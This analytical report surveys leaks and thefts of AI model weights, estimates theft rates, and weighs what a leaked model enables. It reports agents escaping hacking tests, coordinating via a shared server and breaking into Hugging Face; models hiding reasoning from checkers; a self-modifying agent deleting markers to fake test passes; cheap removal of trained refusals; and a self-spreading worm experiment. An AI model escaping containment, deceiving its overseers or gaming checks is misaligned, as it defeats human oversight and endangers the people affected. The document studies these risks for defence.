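| March 2026 | Anthropic | Draft documents | Website error | Journalists and researchers |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of Claude Code | Packaging error | The public |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of Claude Mythos Preview, but no copy | A contractor's login at a vendor | A small online group |
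| July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Stored passwords and keys, private code | OpenAI's own agents broke in | The agents |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Customer data, keys, unfinished models | Stolen logins, then a hacked supplier | Criminals |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Allegedly, executives' conversations | An engineer allegedly hid a recorder | Unknown |

### Three sets of weights that became public

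In October 2022 a hacker broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing pictures. Its source code and the weights of its image models soon appeared online, and users of the message board 4chan shared them. The models were versions of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, but NovelAI had trained them further on anime drawings. They could run on a gaming PC, and within days hobbyists were using them at home. Hobbyists also blended the weights with those of other models, and the results circulated for years under new names.

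Meta's LLaMA seems to have leaked without a break-in. Meta announced this family of language models in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who was probably an approved researcher or someone a researcher had shared the files with. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were downloading the files directly from one another's computers, so there was no central copy to remove.

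Outsiders then improved the model quickly. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. By the middle of March a team at Stanford had turned the smallest version into Alpaca, a chatbot that followed instructions, for less than $600. The Stanford team had permission to use LLaMA, but after the leak anyone could repeat its work, and many people did. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how it had assessed the risks. A month later Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

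No one has traced a large-scale disaster to LLaMA or its variants. That isn't very reassuring about later models, since even the best variants were weaker than OpenAI's free chatbot at the time.

A more capable model leaked from the French developer Mistral through a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, and users noticed that it closely resembled Mistral's paid models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it. It was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. Mensch didn't demand its removal and only suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. Hobbyists converted the file into a form they could train and merged it with other models.

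At least one of these three leaks, and probably two, came from people outside the developer who had received the weights legitimately, which supports the worry about letting more parties hold them. But Meta and Mistral had sent them to people with no special security and little to lose. A cloud company that could forfeit a contract worth billions of dollars has much more reason to be careful.

### Code, documents and conversations

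Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designed its technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government and had taken no customer data. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024. According to its report, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The hacker did get algorithmic insight, and outsiders can't tell whether it helped anybody.

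Staff chat is still a weak point. In *AI #192*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how hackers looking for security holes to report got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service its employees use, through flaws in other companies' products. A spy could have read the same messages.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to his personal account in May 2022 and took thousands of pages. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he worked with one Chinese technology company and founded another. When Google questioned him about an upload in December 2023, he signed a statement that he had deleted what he took. Google discovered the earlier copying only after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing.

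A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files he stole would have helped someone build a data centre for training models, but the charges didn't involve any model's weights. Building a data centre and training a model in it is slower than using stolen weights, but the files might be worth more to a government with long-term plans.

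Anthropic accidentally leaked internal material twice within a week in March 2026. A settings mistake in its website's publishing system left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos that warned about the model's hacking ability. Anthropic closed the gap after journalists at Fortune asked about it. A few days later, the company shipped an update of its programming tool, Claude Code, with a file from which anyone could reconstruct about half a million lines of source code.

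Claude Code is a scaffold, and the leaked source showed how it gives a model tools, manages the model's memory and asks the user for permission. It also revealed features that Anthropic hadn't launched. Copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. Anthropic asked GitHub to take them down, but the request also covered thousands of legitimate projects, and Anthropic withdrew most of it. By then programmers were rewriting the tool in other languages, which makes a copyright claim harder to win.

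Anthropic blamed human error for both accidents, neither of which exposed any weights. They showed that a company can spend heavily on keeping spies out and still publish its own files by mistake.

### Using a restricted model without copying it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online chat had been using it since the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a login for a system run by one of its vendors.

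The group worked out where the new model was in that system with the help of information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor's attackers had got in through a tampered piece of open-source software. The tampering therefore contributed to strangers using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

The members told Bloomberg that they wanted to play with new models and had avoided hacking tasks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the group had got beyond the vendor's system. Because the group had no copy of the weights, Anthropic could cut off its access, but only after learning about it, apparently from a journalist.

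In "LLMjacking", criminals take over a company's account for a paid model and resell access to it, leaving the victim with the bill. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Some gangs now specialise in breaking in and leave the reselling to others.

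### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer tried to record secrets by hiding a recorder in the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. They say he first used one of OpenAI's AI agents to find out where the company's leaders met with outside partners. He earned $385,000 a year and had been at the company since about July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026).

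Prosecutors also say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a Saudi AI project. The FBI arrested him on 9 October 2026, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations, or trying to, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. They have not charged him with spying for a government. A judge ordered him detained on 19 October, which is not a finding of guilt.

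OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to Geo.tv (2026). The company said this only five days after the arrest, while the investigation was still under way. The claim is plausible, because stealing files doesn't require a microphone. But a recording of executives could reveal which research methods work, what the company plans to build and what it tells the government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned about this kind of loss.

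The investigators also said that a bag found in the building held the engineer's wallet, his ID and a similar recorder. Insider cases tend to become public when somebody leaves evidence behind, so the known cases are a poor guide to how many careful spies there are.

### Agents inside OpenAI's own systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems, as the company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents had escaped from their hacking tests through a server that supplied them with software. They had also used that server as a message board to swap passwords and results.

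On 19 July agents gained administrator control over part of the cloud system that OpenAI uses for research. This gave them login tokens for several services, including one that stores passwords and keys. They could read 956 of these secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same day, agents running on a different model regained administrator access to the software server, using keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage.

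No outsider had asked the agents to steal anything. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated their behaviour and concluded in August that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. During the attack, agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. A model can apparently cause a leak as a side effect of trying to do well on a test.

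It is less clear whether the agents could have reached weights. OpenAI reports that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked down their weights, but it found one more version running on 29 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using, and began changing the keys that protect the weights.

Copies of the weights were therefore in ordinary research storage, and OpenAI decided afterwards that they needed stronger protection. It may have feared that the stolen logins would give access to the copies, or it may mainly have wanted to stop anyone from running the models. Neither possibility is evidence that an agent copied any weights, and most of the 956 secrets may have been unrelated to them.

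OpenAI's slow response is a worse sign for leak prevention. In May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and the internet. An alarm on 27 June led staff to the hacking tests, but they let the tests continue. They took the compromised server offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI began to contain the break-in only after another alarm on 19 July, 22 days after the one in June. That is longer than the 19 days a thief would need to copy out the 2.1-terabyte model in the earlier example, although the July interruption would have slowed such a thief.

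### Has anyone stolen a leading developer's weights?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two of the three public leaks fit this finding fairly easily. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu had probably received the files with permission, or got them from someone who had. They broke the conditions of access, which most people would call a leak rather than a theft.

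NovelAI is harder to reconcile with the finding, because a hacker broke in and the weights leaked. The company's announcement confirmed the loss of software and source code but didn't mention models, so arguably nobody had officially confirmed the theft of weights. The finding also appears in a discussion of security at leading AI companies, and NovelAI was never one of those. The finding matches the public record on frontier developers but seems too strong if applied to every company that trains a model.

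Bengio and colleagues mention other breaches at leading companies, including one in which intruders got into Microsoft's email. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, so it probably holds frontier weights, though the intruders apparently didn't reach the systems where it stores them.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft since December 2025 happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models, many of them open-weight, for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that criminals had been using its internal logins. It first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, but later reported "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for some accounts, in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*.

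Intruders returned on 24 October through a cloud supplier that hosted Fireworks's development machines. They gained access to tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The Russian business publication Инк reports that Fireworks said the compromised data included model weights.

The intruders may well have stolen weights, but "impact" could also mean that they only looked at the models or damaged them. An incomplete model is presumably one that a customer was still training, quite possibly from an open model that anyone can download. Fireworks believes the first group mainly wanted to use other people's AI accounts. Nobody has reported that a frontier developer's closed model was among the files.

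The Fireworks case is better evidence about suppliers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) traces incidents at Uber, Notion and the coding company Cursor to a breach at Fireworks. A key that Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of coding-agent records that still contained passwords. Those passwords led to a tampered Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. At Uber, the intruder used Fireworks's valid login to read drivers' licence details without setting off any alarms. If a cloud company's login gave access to a frontier model's weights, the developer might not notice a theft either.

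A year later, the finding by Bengio and colleagues still seems to hold for frontier developers. The public record contains no confirmed theft of their weights. It does include one suspected insider, who apparently didn't take any, and one break-in by agents that may or may not have come close to taking them.

### A rough rate per holder-year

A holder-year is one organisation keeping valuable unpublished weights for one year. Since the start of 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have each kept such weights for about four years, and xAI and Mistral for about three. That makes 22 holder-years. Microsoft has hosted OpenAI's models for about four years, and Amazon has hosted Anthropic's for about three. If both keep copies of the weights, the total is 29.

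Nobody has confirmed a theft in those 29 holder-years. If each holder had a 10% chance per year of suffering a theft that became public, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the rate of publicly known thefts is probably below 10% per year. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, adds one imaginary holder-year with a theft and one without. This gives an estimate of 1 in 31, or about 3% per year.

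This is close to the 3 to 4% implied by the Metaculus forecasts. At 3% per holder, a model with four holders would have about an 11% chance per year of a publicly known theft, and a model with two holders about 6%.

The rate is higher if it includes every leak of weights, not just theft by intruders. Meta and Mistral each had one model leak, which makes two leaks in the developers' 22 holder-years, or about 9% a year. With only two events, the true rate could be from about 1% to 33%. Both leaks happened in the first 13 months, and no similar one has become public in the nearly three years since. Developers may have learned not to send valuable files to people they can't supervise. Some also began to publish the kind of model that used to be leaked.

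Meta and Mistral probably lost their models through outside recipients, so a fairer estimate would also count the recipients' holder-years. Nobody has published those numbers. If 500 research groups had LLaMA for a week (about ten holder-years) and ten customers had miqu for four months (about three), two leaks in those 13 holder-years would be a rate of about 15% per holder-year.

But this rate counts only models that leaked. Meta also sent OPT-175B to researchers on request, and it hadn't leaked about eight months later. If 200 groups had it for that time, they would add 133 holder-years, and the rate would fall to about 1.4%. We therefore can't use the record to estimate the risk from outside recipients even to within a factor of ten. We can't estimate a rate from the NovelAI theft either, because there may be thousands of small companies with unpublished models, and nobody has counted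 how many have had them stolen.

All these figures leave out thefts that never become public. If only one theft in five becomes known, 29 holder-years without a known theft would be compatible with a true rate of almost 50% a year. One in five is a guess, though not an absurd one, since OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year and Google took about a year and a half to discover most of Ding's copying. California's reporting rule wouldn't cover most thefts of weights. Disclosure may improve if Anthropic completes the stock-market listing it has filed for, because listed American companies must tell investors about serious cyber incidents.

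The old rate may also be a poor guide because a frontier model is worth much more to a thief than it was in 2023. LLaMA was weaker than a free chatbot, whereas Mythos can find security flaws that a government would pay a great deal for. AI agents have also made break-ins easier. However, several developers have tightened their security since the early leaks, and running a modern frontier model takes far more hardware than most hobbyists own.

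Criminals currently seem to prefer stealing access to models, because they can sell it the same day and the victim pays for the chips. A state is more likely to want the weights and to keep the theft quiet. The lack of public leaks since January 2024 is therefore fairly good evidence that careless customers no longer leak frontier weights, but weak evidence that no government has them.

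## What someone can do with a leaked model

The developer of a stolen model can't monitor how the thief uses it or cut off the thief's access, and may not know the copy exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for models that developers publish on purpose. The developer can't trace misuse to a particular download, and its fixes reach only the people who choose to install them. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, the company that developed GLM-5.2.

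### Removing the safeguards

A thief automatically escapes the filters that screen requests and answers, because these are separate programs on the developer's servers and aren't part of the weights. But refusals are trained into the weights, so the thief has to train them away.

Removing a model's safeguards has been cheap for years. Removing them from Llama 2 in 2023 cost about $200. In 2024 the researcher Dmitrii Volkov removed them from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in half an hour on a single chip, which would cost a few dollars to rent. Larger models need more chips, but size by itself seems to add little protection. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that safeguards hide more dangerous ability in larger models, so removing them makes a bigger difference.

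Only one person has to remove the model's refusals, because anyone can copy the altered model. Training a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose sometimes weakens its refusals unintentionally, so even a well-meaning holder may end up with a model less safe than the developer's.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff tried to make the most dangerous version they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. The staff used OpenAI's training software, which is probably better than anything most attackers have.

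The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It then refused almost none, and it did about as well as before on general science questions.

For biology, the researchers also trained the altered model to search the web and gave it practice questions. Four tests covered practical know-how, mistakes in laboratory instructions, failed experiments, and planning a biological attack. On the planning test, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even though the researchers had created extra practice material for that skill.

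The altered model scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, on the know-how test and lower on the other three. In separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The lead over R1 may exaggerate the danger that gpt-oss added, because nobody had given R1 the same harmful training.

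The researchers trained the model to hack using 264 competition puzzles, in which players break into a program to find hidden text. This barely improved its score on professional-level puzzles. In simulated computer networks, it failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that it would solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone inside a company's network would probably set off an alarm first.

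OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model didn't reach the company's "High" danger level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Outsiders can't tell how close the model came. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but didn't share them. OpenAI also hadn't asked METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined attacker, a group that includes most states.

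The study is reassuring about gpt-oss but not about stronger models. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding web search, so the training mainly revealed what the model could already do. In hacking, the model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, used its tools clumsily and gave up on good ideas too early. A model without these faults would be more dangerous even before an attacker modified it. Wallace and colleagues expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High.

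### Making weights resist retraining

Of the safeguards meant to survive retraining, the most promising is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a new owner can't restore knowledge that the model never had. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining much better than models that developers correct after training, and do just as well on unrelated tasks. However, one of the main experiments, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), used models with only 6.9 billion parameters.

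OpenAI tried a milder form of data filtering with gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of some biological data in its training. Once researchers had removed the model's refusals, it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. Halving may not be enough, since the remaining data can contain much of the same information as the data removed.

Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds online. Researchers also don't know exactly which training material produces which abilities. And filtering makes some products hard to build. Removing everything about hacking from Mythos's training data, for example, would ruin its ability to find security flaws.

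Other methods try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, but they mostly just hide it. Researchers have broken some of the best methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Some tests have also overstated how well safeguards resist attack. A newer idea is to store dangerous abilities in a separate part of the model that the developer can withhold, but researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

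Encryption could protect better against theft specifically. If the chips run a model only with a secret key, a thief needs both the weights and the key. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier-sized model. For now, a developer should assume that whoever steals its weights can use all the knowledge in the model.

### The cost of running a trillion parameters

The thief also needs somewhere to run the model. The table shows what it takes to run a model with one trillion parameters on Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The chips usually come in servers of eight, and some memory has to stay free for the text the model is working on. The rent is based on $3 per chip per hour, a fairly typical price in 2025, though prices vary a lot.

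| Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | Fewest H100s that could hold them | H100s in full servers | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 25 | 32 | $96 |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 | 16 | $48 |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 | 8 | $24 |

Storing each parameter in 8 bits usually reduces quality only slightly, so $48 an hour is a reasonable estimate, or about $1,150 a day and $35,000 a month. Zhang (2026) puts the price of an H100 at roughly $40,000 in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Sixteen would cost $640,000, not including the servers and electricity. Newer chips have more than twice as much memory, so eight of them could do the same job.

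MIRI's draft treaty would allow at most sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility, so a thief could run a trillion-parameter model without breaking that rule.

Retraining the whole model takes much more hardware. A common method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which means at least 200 H100s, costing about $600 an hour in total. But a thief can remove refusals by adjusting only a small part of the model, which takes little more memory than running it.

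### Weights without the code or the staff

A file of weights does nothing without a program to run it. Free programs can run open-weight models, whose designs are public, but they may not work with a closed model. The thief would then have to find out how the model's layers fit together and how it converts text into numbers. The sizes and labels of the files reveal much of this. A good engineer could probably work out the rest, though a small mistake might turn the answers into nonsense or make them worse in ways that are hard to notice.

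The developer's own software also produces more answers per chip. A thief using a slower substitute might need several times as many chips for the same work, which matters much more to someone running thousands of agents than to someone asking a few questions.

Scaffolds are easier to replace, because the source code of Claude Code leaked in March and free alternatives exist. The developer's staff are harder to replace, because they know which settings work, where the model makes mistakes, and how to train the next version. Without them, the thief's model slowly falls behind its competitors, though it could still do a lot of damage in the first few months after the theft.

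### Individuals, gangs and states

Tse and colleagues divide people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers can adjust a model on a single server, and professional teams can retrain a whole model. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's.

Zhang adds that two attackers with similar resources overall may need very different help. He rates them on technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. He bases his money bands partly on what real attackers have spent, in 2026 dollars. At $48 an hour, each budget would pay for the following:

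| Budget | Time on 16 rented chips | Example in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Less than 21 hours | Stabbing of a British MP in 2010, at most $75 |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | 21 hours to six weeks | Attempt to bomb German trains in 2006 |
| $50,000 to $1 million | Six weeks to 2.4 years | September 11 attacks, about $900,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 2.4 to 24 years | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti gang |
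| Over $10 million | More than 24 years | Sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, about $69 million |

Of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. Most such groups could therefore rent the chips for no more than a few weeks, even if they spent their whole budget on them.

One of Zhang's hypothetical attackers is a radicalised microbiology graduate student working alone. He has access to a university laboratory and several months to prepare, but he has less than $1,000 and knows little about AI. He couldn't set up a stolen frontier model himself, and he could barely pay to run it for a day. But he would be dangerous if somebody else ran an altered copy and sold access to it. Criminals already resell access to stolen AI accounts, so they would have customers for an altered model too.

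Zhang's other example is a gang of five hackers who want money quickly. They have up to $1 million, rented equipment and reasonable technical skills, but know little about their targets. A stolen model could supply that knowledge. In 2025 the median intruder spent 14 days in a victim's network before someone noticed. Running the model for all 14 days would cost about $16,000, which is small compared with a large ransom. The gang could also charge the chip rental to a hacked company's cloud account.

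A state could buy hundreds of chips, hire engineers to replace the missing software, and retrain the model for its own purposes. How much it gains depends on what it already has. China already has strong models, so a stolen American one might put it only a few months ahead of where it would otherwise be. A poorer state with a weapons programme but no serious AI industry might gain more, if it could get the chips.

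Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because few others can run or retrain them. That seems right for the first weeks after a leak, but it may stop being true if a capable team publishes a smaller imitation or someone offers an altered version of the leaked model as a service.

### How much help the models give

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. It warned that ruling out the next level of danger with existing methods might soon be difficult or impossible.

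David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer may therefore add safeguards because it can't rule out danger, even if the model would have been harmless without them.

The best direct test in biology found little benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. One group had mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group finished the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

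The trial is a good reason not to treat written tests as proof of danger. The altered gpt-oss could beat experts at planning an attack on paper, but a plan doesn't give a novice the skill to keep cells alive. The trial is much weaker evidence about Zhang's graduate student, who already has laboratory skills, or about a state with its own scientists. It is also weak evidence about models from late 2026, which no comparable laboratory trial has tested.

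The evidence on hacking is more worrying than the evidence on biology, because a hacker needs no laboratory. In 2025, gpt-oss failed in every simulated network when it was given no hints. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with real defences. On current evidence, a leaked frontier model would probably increase the danger from hackers more than the danger from amateur biologists.

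### Models that never went on sale

The most valuable model to steal may be one that the public has never used. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies use new models internally for weeks or months before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

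During this period no legal download is as good, so a leak adds the most risk. Software companies also haven't had time to use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one on sale, and may be harder. Fewer outside companies hold it, but more of the developer's staff and agents may be able to use it with few restrictions.

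Developers also keep versions without safeguards, known as "helpful-only" models, to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a virology trial. The models that broke into Hugging Face included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

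Stealing a helpful-only version would save a state little work, since its engineers could remove the refusals themselves. It would help a less skilled thief more, because he could use the model immediately and wouldn't risk damaging it through clumsy retraining.

Some of these models may never go on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees want to keep such models inside the company, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources may not be typical of the staff, but neither company denied a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't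 make it safe".

Keeping a model internal limits how many parties have it, but it also gives a state more reason to steal the model, because no competitor can buy it.

The employees worried more about controlling the models than about theft. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models are hard to contain in tests, and that some hide their reasoning or give the people checking them a misleading account of it. A thief would have the same trouble controlling one of these models, and would lack the developer's monitoring tools and the researchers who had studied it.

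## What self-modification and added agency change

Some new holders of a leaked model wouldn't try to control it. They could give it a goal, some tools and an internet connection and leave it running, or let it alter its own code and weights. The people most worried about leaks expect these changes to multiply the danger. Whether that happens depends on how much each change improves the model and whether one improvement makes the next one easier.

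### Early agents, and what a better scaffold adds

In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, one of the programs that hobbyists built around GPT-4 that spring. The user typed a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 for the next step, such as searching the web or writing a file. The program then carried out that step and sent the result back to GPT-4 with a request for another. This continued until GPT-4 marked the job as finished or the user stopped the program.

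Within days, an anonymous user launched ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT with goals that included destroying humanity. The user had turned off the setting that requires a human to approve each step. ChaosGPT got only as far as looking up the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested, posting about it on Twitter, and asking another AI agent for help, which that agent refused.

ChaosGPT had all the freedom it needed but little ability. Agents of that period lost track of what they had done and rarely recovered from mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair an error, it completes a 50-step task only about 8% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a useless agent dangerous, even if its goal and tools stay the same.

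Some of that gain can come from outside the model. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools, wrapping it in a scaffold, and having it produce many answers and pick the best. For most techniques, a developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power in training to get the same improvement, and for some, more than 20 times. Developing a technique usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

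The techniques overlap, and researchers mostly measured each one on tests that suited it, so the gains can't be multiplied together. But the survey suggests that a developer's safety tests go out of date, because they measure a model with the scaffolds available at the time, and someone who has the weights can add newer ones later.

### A worm on 33 computers

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Older worms, such as the one that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so a software update could stop them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each computer. They used an unaltered open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single chip. When the worm took over a computer with a suitable chip, it could run another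 copy of the model there.

The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual computers and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 security flaws, gained administrator access to 23.1 computers, and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven in two runs. The researchers write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%, and they seem to have divided by the 31.3 flaws it found instead of the 33 computers.

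Individual attacks often failed, mostly because the model made errors in the attack code. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark multiplies the success rates of the three stages and gets about 37% for a complete attack. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts on the same computer would succeed about 75% of the time, and the worm had a week to retry.

The worm also exploited flaws that became public after the model's training ended. It used published descriptions of flaws from April and May 2026 to attack three additional computers, and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Companies often take weeks or months to install updates, so many would still be vulnerable to a worm that can use new flaws this quickly.

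The test network was an easy target. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every computer, and none of the computers had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers also gave the worm ready-made tools for installing its copies, because the model kept making mistakes without them. During the main runs, all the copies used a shared pool of chips, which probably made the spread faster. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a newly captured chip in 22 of 32 attempts. Nobody tried to remove any copies, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would survive in a company that was looking for them.

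The worm didn't depend on a leak, because anyone could legally download its model. A stolen frontier model would presumably make fewer coding mistakes, but it would be too big to spread this way, since it might need 16 powerful chips and most office networks have none. The worm's copies could instead send their queries to a model on one rented group of chips, but the police could then stop every copy by switching those chips off. For this danger, a leak of a small, unusually capable model might matter more than a leak of the biggest one.

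### Systems that rewrite their own scaffold

The mildest self-modification leaves the weights alone. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Its name refers to a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. The Darwin version tries changes out instead:

1. Start a collection with one simple agent, a scaffold around the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
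2. Choose an agent from the collection, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. Have it study records of its failures, propose an improvement, and write that improvement into its own code.
4. Test the new version on programming problems.
5. Add it to the collection if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen, and go back to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have thought of most of the changes, such as better tools for editing files, or trying several solutions and choosing the best. The changes also helped when the agent ran on a different model.

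One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, so a small company could afford it. The company could also use a rented model, because the run never changed the model's weights. A leak mainly removes the developer's chance to notice such a run and stop it.

The researchers also asked the system to fix its habit of claiming to have run tests that it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect these false claims. The researchers noticed because they kept a history of every change and read it. The worm could alter its own code too, so Guan and colleagues didn't trust its records and checked each computer directly. Someone rushing to use a newly stolen model might not review its changes or check the computers directly.

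### Models that edit weights

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a 7-billion-parameter model help retrain itself. The model read a passage, wrote its own study notes, and trained briefly on them. The researchers then rewarded it for notes that led to better answers. Its score on questions about the passages, answered without the text, rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it learned new passages, it began to forget earlier ones.

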